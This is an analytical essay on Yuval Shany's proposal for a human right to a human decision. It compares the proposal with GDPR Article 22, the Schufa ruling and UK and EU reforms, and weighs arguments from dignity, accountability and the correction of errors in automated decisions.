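# Yuval Shany's proposed human right to a human decision

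## Shany's claim and how a digital right becomes a human right

Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, argues that international human rights law should entitle everyone to insist that a human, not an AI system alone, makes or meaningfully reviews important decisions about them. He calls this the right to a human decision, or the right not to be subject to automated decision-making. A decision is automated in this sense if a computer system produces it and no human makes or effectively reviews it. He is concerned with decisions that have serious consequences, such as those about immigration status, welfare benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment.

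Shany holds the Hersch Lauterpacht Chair in International Law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to the University of Oxford's profile *Professor Yuval Shany*, he sat on the UN Human Rights Committee from 2013 to 2020 and chaired it in 2018–2019. The committee monitors how states carry out the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. He wrote the 2025 version of his proposal as a fellow of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

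People in the European Union, China and some African countries already have legal protection against certain automated decisions, which is part of what Shany proposes. His argument is about whether this digital right can become a human right.

### Digital rights and human rights

A digital right is a legal right that technology law gives people as users, consumers or "data subjects" (EU law's term for people whose personal data an organisation processes). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains many digital rights, but these are not necessarily human rights. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* (December 2023), a short summary of a longer draft paper, lists universality, inalienability and state obligations as the features that distinguish human rights from digital rights.

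Universality means that the right belongs to every human being, whatever their status or conduct. Because the right does not depend on either, nobody can take it away, which lawyers call inalienability. States may still restrict most human rights, but only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. A human right is a claim against the state with jurisdiction over the person. That state must respect the right and protect the person from others who would infringe it, including technology companies.

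In his 2025 white paper *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany added two more features. The first is elevated status. Human rights often rank with constitutional law, and a government needs a strong justification to limit them. The second, which he offers more tentatively, is an intermediate level of specificity. The main human rights treaties each list roughly ten to thirty rights. They typically define a right's scope, its accompanying duties and the conditions for restricting it, but rarely go into technical detail. By this measure, he finds much of the EU's AI Act too technical and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI too open-ended to give governments much guidance.

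Suppose lending software turns down a loan applicant. The GDPR helps her only if her case is connected to the EU, and even then, if she gave explicit consent, the lender may be free to let software decide. A human right would cover her wherever she lived. Her state would have to protect her from the lender and justify any exception under the three-part test.

### The laws that already contain the right

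The oldest law in Shany's survey is France's 1978 ban on relying solely on automated profiling for certain decisions about human conduct. The EU adopted a version of this rule in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, as a right to opt out of automated decisions that have legal effects or significantly affect a person. Member states wrote the directive into their national laws. In 2016 the EU replaced the directive with the GDPR, whose Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and allows several exceptions.

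Similar rules then appeared elsewhere, including in the consumer data laws of several US states. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and reject a decision made only by automated means. The US government's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles, included the ability to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". By November 2025, Shany described the Blueprint as "now-abandoned".

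The right also appears in two treaties, which together have ratifications from European and non-European states. In 2014, the African Union adopted the Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data. It prohibits basing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person. It entered into force in June 2023, and Shany counted 15 states parties and 12 further signatories that December.

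The second treaty is Convention 108+, the 2018 modernised data protection convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may also join it. The convention needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Shany counted 31 in December 2023, and Moldova's on 15 May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Three ratifications in about 29 months is slow progress for a treaty that Shany cites as a sign of growing international acceptance.

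### The pattern of justification

Shany posted the longer paper, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, as a draft in November 2023. Its abstract describes a more modest project than the advocacy its title suggests. Shany (2023) examines what he calls "quality control" for new human rights. He sorts the reasons that lawmakers and campaigners have given for recognizing new rights into moral claims, problem analysis and broad political support, then asks whether the reasons given for a right to a human decision fit the same pattern. He calls these criteria "mostly descriptive", since they record how people have justified new rights rather than how anyone ought to. But he thinks they can help to "evaluate and predict" whether a candidate right is ready for full legal recognition.

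Shany applies the pattern in his December summary, and the moral case is the best-supported part of his argument. He draws its claims from preambles, explanatory reports and drafting records. In these texts, lawmakers object that automated decisions can be arbitrary, discriminatory and unaccountable, that they exclude people from decisions about their own lives, and that they offend human dignity by replacing a person with their "data shadow". Shany sees the same values behind established rights such as due process and equality, and concludes that the new right would fit well among them.

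Problem analysis, as Shany defines it, involves an assessment of costs and benefits that favours the new right, but he reports only reasons for concern. Lawmakers point to the speed of AI development, its spread into new areas of life and its uncertain effects, and they are particularly worried about facial recognition in policing and predictive software in the courts. Shany's summary does not weigh these concerns against the cost of human review or the errors that human decision-makers make. He took up part of the cost side in the 2025 white paper, where he accepts that scale, cost and efficiency can justify automation in matters such as calculating tax rates or issuing parking tickets.

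Shany admits that broad political support for the right from nations across the world "tends not to be asserted" by the lawmakers who introduce it. He expects this to change, because digital rights instruments are spreading fast in both the global north and the global south. When he wrote, the right therefore met at most two parts of his pattern, and he relied on a forecast for the third.

Some later evidence supports the forecast. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that political entities with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right, including the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. But many of these endorsements are in AI ethics guidelines, which governments can easily adopt or drop, and they have drawn relatively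 little public attention.

The pattern is also hard to use for prediction. If Shany drew it mainly from rights that later won recognition, it shows what those rights had in common, but proposed rights that failed may also have had moral claims and alarming problems behind them. Predicting which rights will win recognition would require comparing the two groups.

### Whether many laws add up to a human right

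The survey shows that lawmakers in very different political systems saw a need to limit automated decisions. It is harder to conclude from this that a human right is emerging.

One problem is that the laws are not independent. The directive grew out of the French law, the GDPR grew out of the directive, and Shany writes that EU legislation strongly influenced several of the later instruments. A dozen governments reaching the same conclusion separately would be better evidence than a dozen adapting one text. This weakens the inference but does not defeat it, since China and the African Union were free to leave the rule out.

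The laws also differ over what the right is, though they agree that something must be done about automated decisions. Shany concedes that its contents are "at a state of flux". Some laws ban certain decisions, others let people opt out, and others provide an appeal. Convention 108+, the loosest, bars significant automated decisions about a person taken "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Read literally, this is closer to a right to be heard than to a right to a human decision.

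The largest gap concerns what kind of laws these are, because a rule can be nearly universal without being a human right. Most countries require seat belts in cars, but nobody infers a human right to a seat belt. For this reason, a practice counts towards customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do, only if states follow it from a sense of legal obligation. Shany's own account of how human rights develop supports this. Shany (2023) wrote in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* that international law evolves through distinct political "acts of recognition", by which he means the adoption of specific legal instruments and the actual practice of states. A consumer or data protection statute is an act of recognition of some kind, but it recognises a right of consumers or data subjects.

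Shany acknowledged in 2023 that the spread of a digital right does not automatically make it a human right, but he offered further evidence that the change was under way. The right had appeared in documents with a constitutional character, including the American Blueprint, digital rights charters in Italy, Spain and Portugal, and a 2022 EU declaration. The protection of human rights is also the stated purpose of Convention 108+.

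That evidence has become less convincing, and Shany himself has made the most thorough case against it. In the 2025 white paper, he compared the instruments with his list of features and found that none fully matched it.

| Instrument | What resembles a human right | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Level of detail | Needs an EU connection; gives way to explicit consent; has wide exceptions |
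| Malabo Convention | Level of detail; protects any "person"; no explicit consent exception | No link to Africa's human rights court and commission |
| Convention 108+ | Level of detail; language and purpose of human rights | Not in force by the May 2026 count; a separate committee would monitor it |
| White House Blueprint | Level of detail; meant to influence how courts read constitutional rights | Not binding; addressed mainly to developers and deployers; abandoned |

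Shany (2025) drew the same conclusion in *How far can you go?*, a journal article that appeared in the same month. He argues that the rights in the GDPR, Convention 108+ and the Malabo Convention are "human rights-like" but not full-fledged human rights. He thinks they could still serve as models for drafting and as a source of case law for a later human right.

Two episodes from Europe, where the rule is oldest, support this cooler reading. In the Schufa case, about a credit-scoring agency, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice tied the GDPR rule to the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. The court decided the case in December 2023 without invoking the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which contains those two rights. Shany suspects that the judges doubted whether the rights extend that far, though they may not have needed them to decide the case. In the second episode,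 the drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention considered adding a detailed list of rights. People involved in the negotiations told Shany that the drafters dropped the idea because agreement did not look politically feasible.

The UN General Assembly recognized the right to a healthy environment as a human right in a July 2022 resolution. No comparable resolution names the right to a human decision, and Shany wrote in 2023 that one from the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council would speed up its recognition. For now, "candidate right", a label he uses, fits the evidence better than "emerging right".

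### From description to advocacy

Shany's position changed with his assessment of the evidence. At the end of 2023 he wrote that the transformation from digital right to human right was "already occurring" and that the right was "well on its way" to recognition. In November 2024, in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, he still called it "new or emerging". A year later he opened the white paper with the finding that "few if any effective processes of normative adjustment" had taken place in international human rights law in response to AI. He argues there that only a new human right would fully protect the interests at stake, and he includes it among seven rights for an international AI bill of human rights.

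The change is more in emphasis than in belief. The 2023 summary already contained a suggestion for the UN, and the white paper still treats the overlap between existing instruments as a sign of growing international support. *It's the end of the offline world as we know it*, an article Shany wrote with Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky before either text, presented the right as one of two prototypes for new digital human rights.

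But the two positions need different arguments. A prediction that states will recognise a right has to be judged by what states do, and their record since 2023 is mixed at best. A proposal that they should recognise it can be sound even if they are reluctant, but its supporters have to show that the right would protect something important without unacceptable drawbacks, and that existing human rights do not already protect it. Since a global treaty looks unlikely, Shany's white paper recommends starting with soft law, meaning a declaration that does not bind states but can guide how courts read existing treaties and prepare the ground for later ones.

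## What the right would require, compared with GDPR Article 22

Shany takes Article 22 of the GDPR as a starting point. His right would cover more decisions and give organisations fewer ways to avoid it, but it would sometimes allow software to make the first decision, as long as a human can hear an appeal.

### The conditions and exceptions in Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions about them that are made by automated processing alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a welfare benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

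EU regulators' guidelines, which the Dutch data protection authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warn that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". An employee who clicks "approve" on whatever the software produces is not enough, because the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Article 22 permits even a serious, fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. The GDPR's non-binding preamble lists human review among these measures, but Article 22 does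 not. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### Credit scores as decisions

In the Schufa case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice considered a process split between two organisations. Schufa, a private German credit agency, supplied negative information about a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the data behind the credit score, Schufa outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

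If the court had accepted this argument, applicants would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender that made the decision did not know how Schufa had calculated the score, and Schufa, which did know, had not made the decision. The court instead ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

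The ruling also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The wording, a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions, could otherwise have meant that organisations may automate them until someone objects. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the prohibition to apply, so the position is unclear where a bank gives equal weight to the score, the applicant's income and her job security.

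### The scope of Shany's right

The 2025 white paper describes a right with a similar outline. The main differences are in how it treats recommendations and exceptions.

| | Article 22 | Shany's right to a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Those with significant implications, such as immigration status, welfare eligibility, jobs and promotions, credit and health treatment |
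| Decisions left out | Those with lesser effects | Trivial or low-risk matters, such as social media feeds and eligibility for sales promotions |
| Recommendations | Covered if the recipient draws strongly on them, after Schufa | Covered if people treat them as decisions or are likely to follow them routinely |
| AI assistance | Allowed if a human is meaningfully involved | Allowed if humans oversee it effectively or hear appeals |
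| Grounds for full automation | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | Restrictions that pass the three-part test; limited weight for consent |

Shany cites Schufa in support of his rule on recommendations, but his wording is slightly broader. The court looked at what lenders actually did with the scores, while Shany would also cover recommendations that people are likely to follow. A regulator could therefore apply his test to a new system before there was data on how often officials overrode it.

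Organisations would also have to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, unless the matter is trivial or the use of AI is obvious. Without this notice, an applicant could not know that she had a right to invoke. Shany pairs the right to a human decision with a right to human-to-human interaction, which concerns relationships such as those between teacher and student or doctor and patient.

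### A ban, an opt-out or an appeal

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms the right could take, which place the burden on different people: a right to exclude machines entirely from certain decisions, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer.

A ban protects people who never complain or never learn that software was involved, but it also binds those who would prefer the software. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that Amnesty International has called for a ban on these systems, which it considers discriminatory. That ban would go further than Article 22 because it would remove the tool even when a human signs the decision.

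With an opt-out, the person has to act before the decision, and the organisation has to keep enough staff to handle an unknown number of requests. An appeal is usually cheaper because humans review only the contested cases, but people can contest a decision only after it has been applied to them. The EU already uses appeals for online platforms. An algorithm may take down a post, and "appropriately qualified staff" become involved only afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

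Lawmakers often leave unclear what form human involvement must take. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found that some US bills prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, while others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker or call for "meaningful review". Depending on the bill, a human may decide from the outset, on request or only on appeal.

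Shany's starting point is that people should be able, as far as possible, to opt out of AI systems "or to challenge their decisions before humans", and he adds something close to a ban for the gravest cases. The white paper does not specify who chooses between opting out and appealing. If the organisation may choose, it will probably choose appeals, and the right would then guarantee a human decision only after the AI has made one.

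### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 and Shany's right both permit AI assistance, so both depend on telling a human decision from an automated one. *The right to human decision* objects that this line is not always clear, and that hybrid decision-makers, which combine humans and AI, will blur it further. A loan officer might read an AI-written summary of an application, look at a score from another system and edit a letter that a third has drafted. The letter would carry her name, but it would be hard to say how much of the decision was hers. There are also many arrangements between full human control and none. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes people who take an active part in a system's operation from supervisors who intervene only when necessary.

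Shany's condition of meaningful review partly avoids the question of who made the decision, because it depends on what the reviewer can do. If a second loan officer can look at a refused application afresh and change the result, nobody has to work out whether the first officer or the software refused it.

Shany does not define meaningful review. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came closer to a definition in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its warning that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. In the committee's view, reviewers need enough information and independence to form their own objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that they also need genuine permission and practical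 power to act on that view in the time available.

A court or regulator can check much of this, including whether the reviewer sees the data behind a score, how many minutes she has for each file, and whether her manager penalises her for departing from the recommendation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has similar criteria for hiring. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, a human must consider every candidate, not just the high scorers, and the involvement of specialists who helped to design the scoring model does not count.

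Independence is the hardest of these requirements to secure in a hybrid human-AI process. A reviewer who has seen the AI's score cannot judge the case as if she hadn't, and if she uses AI to summarise the appeal file, she may repeat the original mistake.

The ICML paper's objection has more force at an earlier step, when someone must decide whether Shany's right applies to a recommendation at all. Shany would look at whether people routinely follow the recommendation, but they may do so because it is usually right or because they don't check it. Suppose software is right about 95 claims in every 100. An official who investigated each claim and made no mistakes would agree with it 95 times, while one who approved every recommendation without opening a file would agree 100 times. If the software were right 99 times, the gap would shrink to a single claim. A high agreement rate can therefore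 raise the suspicion that officials aren't checking, but only evidence of how they work can confirm it.

### Limits and consent

States could restrict Shany's proposed right if they met the three-part test for limiting human rights. His examples of acceptable automation are tax calculations and parking tickets, where people may reasonably expect it. Even there, he writes, much may depend on whether people can effectively appeal against mistakes, although the state could charge them reasonable costs.

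The two examples are easy for different reasons. A parking ticket costs the driver little. A tax bill may be large, but calculating it often only requires applying fixed rates to agreed figures. Deciding whether two people who share a flat count as a couple for a benefit claim has more at stake than a parking ticket and requires more judgment than a tax calculation.

Shany's proposed right relies on reasonable expectations, and he says that reasonable expectations of automation may "emerge over time". Because people come to expect whatever agencies do for long enough, a government could narrow the right by disregarding it. To prevent this, courts would have to give more weight to necessity and proportionality than to expectations.

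Shany considers the exceptions in Article 22 "too generous" for a full-fledged human right. He does not discuss them individually, but comparing them with the three-part test helps explain his objection. A lender that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, but not that its reasons outweigh the applicant's interest in a human decision. The EU regulators' guidelines accept, for instance, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. Explicit consent lifts the prohibition without any inquiry into whether automation was a good idea.

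Article 22 is closer to Shany's proposed right than his criticism suggests. People who face an automated decision under the contract or consent exception can still demand human intervention, and Shany accepts an effective appeal to a human elsewhere in his scheme. His criticism applies best to decisions that a law authorises, where the text of Article 22 does not guarantee human intervention.

Shany also objects to the role of consent. He would give it only limited weight where an AI decision could cause serious harm, partly because AI systems can manipulate people into agreeing. In criminal cases and in life-and-death decisions in healthcare, he thinks consent should not suffice, because society has an interest in keeping humans closely involved. For example, a defendant might accept a verdict from software he expects to be lenient, but victims and the public also have a stake in how the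 state decides on punishment.

The medical case is harder, since the patient bears most of the consequences. Taken literally, the rule would also apply to an implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without waiting for a doctor. Shany presumably means choices such as whether to withdraw treatment, but he would need to say so. Outside these areas, he would respect a clear preference for an AI decision when possible, with appropriate safeguards.

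### A refused welfare claim

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit. The agency's software compares her application with earlier ones and gives her a high fraud-risk score. An official sees the score, refuses the claim and signs the letter. Officials at this agency follow the score in 98 cases out of 100. Public bodies in the UK already use AI to detect benefit fraud, according to the parliamentary committee's findings in Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

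The refusal plainly has legal effects under Article 22, but the agency will point to the official's signature and deny that the decision was solely automated. The claimant could reply that the official's involvement was a token gesture, citing the 98 per cent figure and evidence of how long officials spend on each file. She could also argue that the score was itself the decision, because the official drew strongly on it. Schufa concerned a private agency's score and a separate lender's contracts, so a court would have to extend the ruling to two steps inside one public body. It could well do so, though the problem that troubled the court in Schufa is smaller here, since the same agency holds both the score and the file.

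Even if she wins this argument, she may not get a human reviewer. The agency can rely on the exception for decisions that the law authorises. If national law permits automated refusals and provides suitable safeguards, the refusal is lawful, and her remedies depend on that law.

A welfare applicant assessed by a score could invoke Shany's right more easily than Article 22. Shany lists welfare eligibility among the matters his right covers, and a score that officials nearly always follow counts as a decision, even if an official signs the letter. The agency could argue that its officials exercise effective oversight, but if they see only the score and not the data behind it, they lack the information to judge it. The agency would then have to offer her a reviewer who can examine the whole file, form an independent view and award the benefit.

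A government that wanted to withhold this review would have to pass the three-part test. Protecting public money and paying claims quickly are legitimate aims. But the government would have difficulty showing that they require refusals without human review, because the agency could let software approve straightforward claims and have officials examine each claim the software marks for refusal.

The claimant gains less from Shany's right if she can already appeal the refusal to an independent tribunal that rehears the whole case, because an accessible and effective appeal satisfies that right. She would still gain a right to know that software had scored her. The GDPR also requires specific information about automated decisions, but mainly where Article 22 applies, and whether it applies here is in dispute. Neither rule specifies whether she receives any money while she waits.

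### Where Article 22 stands now

The wording of Article 22 has not changed in the EU, but it may soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes this package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs by amending the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission's draft would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate significant decisions. It would keep the existing three grounds but loosen the one for contracts, which an organisation could use even if a human could have made the decision. A lender could then use software to decide on loan applications even if it had enough staff to assess every one.

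The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the 2016 wording applies unless those negotiations produce a new law. Regulators are meanwhile preparing to enforce the current rule. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action.

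The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The safeguards, which have applied since 5 February 2026, include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest the result, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026). The UK has in effect moved from a ban with exceptions to a right of appeal, which Shany accepts as a form of the right to a human decision.

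These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. The housing benefit claimant would therefore have to show that the official's involvement was not meaningful. If she failed, Huq argues, she could still rely on a duty courts recognised in *Tameside* (1976), under which public authorities must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. On this argument, an agency that relies heavily on a risk score should also check whether the system is suitable and reliable. The duty offers modest protection, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

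The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator to fill gaps of this kind. The government had two months to respond to the committee's September 2026 report. It made no commitments by that deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

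## Dignity, accountability and the correction of errors

The right Shany proposes would oblige governments and companies to employ people to make decisions that software could make more cheaply. He offers three reasons: automated decisions offend human dignity, they leave nobody accountable for harm, and they contain mistakes that a human could correct. Only the dignity argument would apply to a system that never made a mistake.

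### Dignity

Shany's dignity argument, set out in his 2024 post for the Institute for Ethics in AI, starts from the premise that respecting a person's dignity means treating her as an individual with worth of her own. He argues that AI systems cannot do this because they process a "data shadow", the records and scores that stand in for her, and feel no empathy or solidarity. He also thinks that the power to decide someone's fate places the decision-maker above her, so an automated decision can suggest that machines rank higher than people. He concludes that people should be able to refuse such decisions or have a human reconsider them.

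But human officials can also be cold and demeaning. Aziz Huq, a professor at the University of Chicago, argues in his law review article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a machine may sometimes harm a person's dignity less than an official would. In an overloaded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may examine someone's failings in public, rank her within minutes and perhaps take a dislike to her. Some people may find impersonal software a relief.

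Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He points to eBay's fully automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. A dispute over an eBay purchase matters much less than a benefit claim, but the example shows that people do not always want a human to decide.

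Shany accepts this, and his right would usually let people who prefer software keep it. But an applicant who opts out of software may still get the cold official Huq describes. Shany could reply that even an unpleasant official, unlike a machine, is her equal. But when an agency's software refuses her claim, the agency exercises power over her, and its managers chose the software and can replace it. Similarly, few drivers feel outranked by the traffic lights they have to obey.

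The complaint about data shadows is more convincing. Officials also work from files, but they can notice when a file leaves something out. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. Predicting whether a tenant will miss rent payments is a different task from deciding whether she deserves another chance. Language models weaken part of this criticism because they can read a tenant's letter in addition to her payment history. It is less clear that they can handle the moral and emotional considerations that Solove and Matsumi think algorithms may never master.

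Even if automated decisions insult people, an insult does not always violate a right. Shany concedes in the Institute for Ethics in AI post that not every personal preference deserves recognition as a right, and he says only that automated decisions rank machines above people "in the eyes of some". He needs a reason that also holds for people who don't feel insulted. Unequal treatment might provide one. If a bank gave wealthy customers a human adviser and let software make the decisions about everyone else, it would demean the others whether or not they minded. But the bank could fix this by automating the decisions for all its customers, so the example supports a right to equal treatment more than a right to a human decision.

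Huq suggests that automated decisions that seem dehumanising today will seem ordinary to the next generation. Shany comes close to agreeing when he writes that human treatment may be near the core of belonging to a human society, "at least at the present transitional phase". If the right depends on current feelings about machines, its justification could disappear as those feelings change.

### Human-to-human interaction

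Shany extends the dignity argument to relationships that may not involve an important decision. He thinks replacing a nurse or a tutor with AI can deprive people of empathy, compassion, humour and friendship. These interactions also involve decisions, since an AI system that looks after patients has to determine how much support each one gets. Under his proposed right to human-to-human interaction, a hospital could still use AI alongside its nurses, and Shany would accept more automation in vocational training and routine consumer complaints.

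Dignity arguably supports a right to human contact better than it supports a right to a human decision. A nurse's visits give a patient company, whereas a loan applicant may never meet the official who assesses her. The official's empathy may influence the decision, but the applicant won't experience it as kindness if she receives only a standard letter. A lender could do more for her dignity by letting software decide and having a person explain the result.

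### Autonomous weapons and the freedom to hold back

Shany developed a different dignity argument with Yahli Shereshevsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they oppose the use of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They accept for the sake of argument that these weapons could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

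Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on a feature of the laws of war, which permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. George Orwell, for instance, recalled that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon that used all the force the law allowed would have fired. They think dignity, for both the soldier who aims and the person he aims at, includes the belief that human choices can still change what happens to us. They conclude that a human should be able to intervene when a weapon engages a target.

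The article's argument rests on soldiers' ability to refrain, even on a whim. It therefore avoids a weakness in arguments from compassion, which is that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty. The article concedes that autonomous weapons might perform so much better than soldiers that the benefits would outweigh the loss of choice, and that weapons that imitated human restraint would weaken the argument. It also finds more support for human control in human rights law than in the laws of war, but acknowledges doubt about whether human rights law already requires it.

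The reasoning applies best to civilian decisions in which the law permits a harsh outcome but doesn't require it. An immigration official may have discretion to let someone stay on compassionate grounds, and a council may be free to write off a debt. Software that always imposed the harsher outcome would remove the possibility of leniency. Much of tax and welfare law gives officials no such choice, so the right would have no discretion to preserve. An agency must pay a claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit, and an official who pays someone who doesn't meet them may be breaking the law.

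Huq also argues that nobody has a right to mercy, because mercy is discretionary. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that they defend only the possibility of mercy. But leniency raises questions of fairness in public administration that it seldom raises in battle, where sparing one enemy does no injustice to the next. An official who waives one family's debt and enforces another's owes the second family an explanation.

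In civilian life, people also have the safeguard of an appeal, which a dead soldier cannot use. An appeal may change the outcome even if software made the first decision, which fits Shany's willingness to accept appeals.

The weapons article also requires less human involvement than Shany's civilian right does. Shany and Shereshevsky think their objection does not directly apply to software that only recommends targets, because the soldier can still formally refuse, even if he feels pressure to comply. By that standard, a housing official who signs whatever the fraud software recommends would satisfy the dignity argument, since she could in theory refuse. Shany's right requires meaningful review, and the reasons for requiring it have to come from accountability or the correction of errors.

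### Accountability

Human rights law entitles victims of violations to an effective remedy, and someone must provide it. With AI, that person or organisation may be hard to find. One company may design a system and another adapt it for a public agency, whose staff then use it in ways neither company foresaw. If the system is also opaque, the victim may not know why it refused her claim. Shany calls this the "many hands" problem and presents the right to a human decision partly as a response to it. A human who makes or reviews the decision could give reasons and answer for the result.

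However, that human may only end up taking the blame for others. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. He warned that oversight policies let software vendors and public agencies shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto low-level staff. A housing official who signs a refusal did not design the fraud score or choose the threshold for rejecting a claim, and may be unable to explain either.

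Liability rules could reach the people who have more control over the system. Shany suggests some as part of a separate right to accountability. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm even if the victim could not prove fault, and a reversed burden of proof would require the company to show that it was not responsible. A victim seeking compensation would gain more from these rules than from a human decision-maker, who might have neither control over the system nor the money to pay.

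Rules requiring explanations could deal with opacity. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask for a clear account of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. But Shany cautions that an explanation must be both understandable and faithful to how the system reached its result, and that this may be impossible for sophisticated systems.

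Huq replies that people are opaque too. An official's stated reasons may leave out a prejudice she does not know she has, and software may be easier to check. An auditor can run the same application through a program many times, changing only the applicant's name, but cannot repeat the test on an official who remembers the file.

If a woman loses her home after being mistakenly refused a benefit, explanation and compensation may both come too late. She needed someone with the authority to pay the benefit before she lost it. Accountability is therefore a better argument for a quick appeal than for having a human make the first decision. How much the appeal helps her depends on whether reviewers can recognise mistakes.

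### Whether human review corrects mistakes

Shany worries that AI systems reproduce the biases in their training data and disadvantage people through characteristics that stand in for race or sex. Their results can also seem arbitrary because they come from correlations rather than reasons. He fears mistakes no human would make, such as operating on the wrong organ. People should have a right to human review if reviewers can catch these errors and the decisions are important enough to justify the effort.

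Huq recounts a case that seems to prove the point. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who then could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it can mislead. Reviewers who correct errors like Taylor's may also overturn correct decisions, so he compares the total number of mistakes with and without review. He considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none justifies a general right.

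Much of Shany's evidence that review adds mistakes comes from criminal justice. In two studies, probation officers who overrode a tool that predicted reoffending made the predictions less accurate overall. He also cites federal sentencing in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

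The probation studies are better evidence than the sentencing studies, because differences in sentencing show that judges disagreed but not which sentences were wrong. The judges had also gained general discretion rather than a duty to check for errors. All these studies predate today's AI systems, which are more capable but may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Michigan's experience with unemployment benefits is more favourable to human involvement. Huq's *Psyche* essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that a system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and that about 85 per cent of these accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44 per cent were false. Human involvement may have nearly halved the rate of false accusations, although the two groups of claims could have differed in other ways. Huq argues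 that 44 per cent is not much better than flipping a coin, and asks whether any affordable system could have detected fraud reliably.

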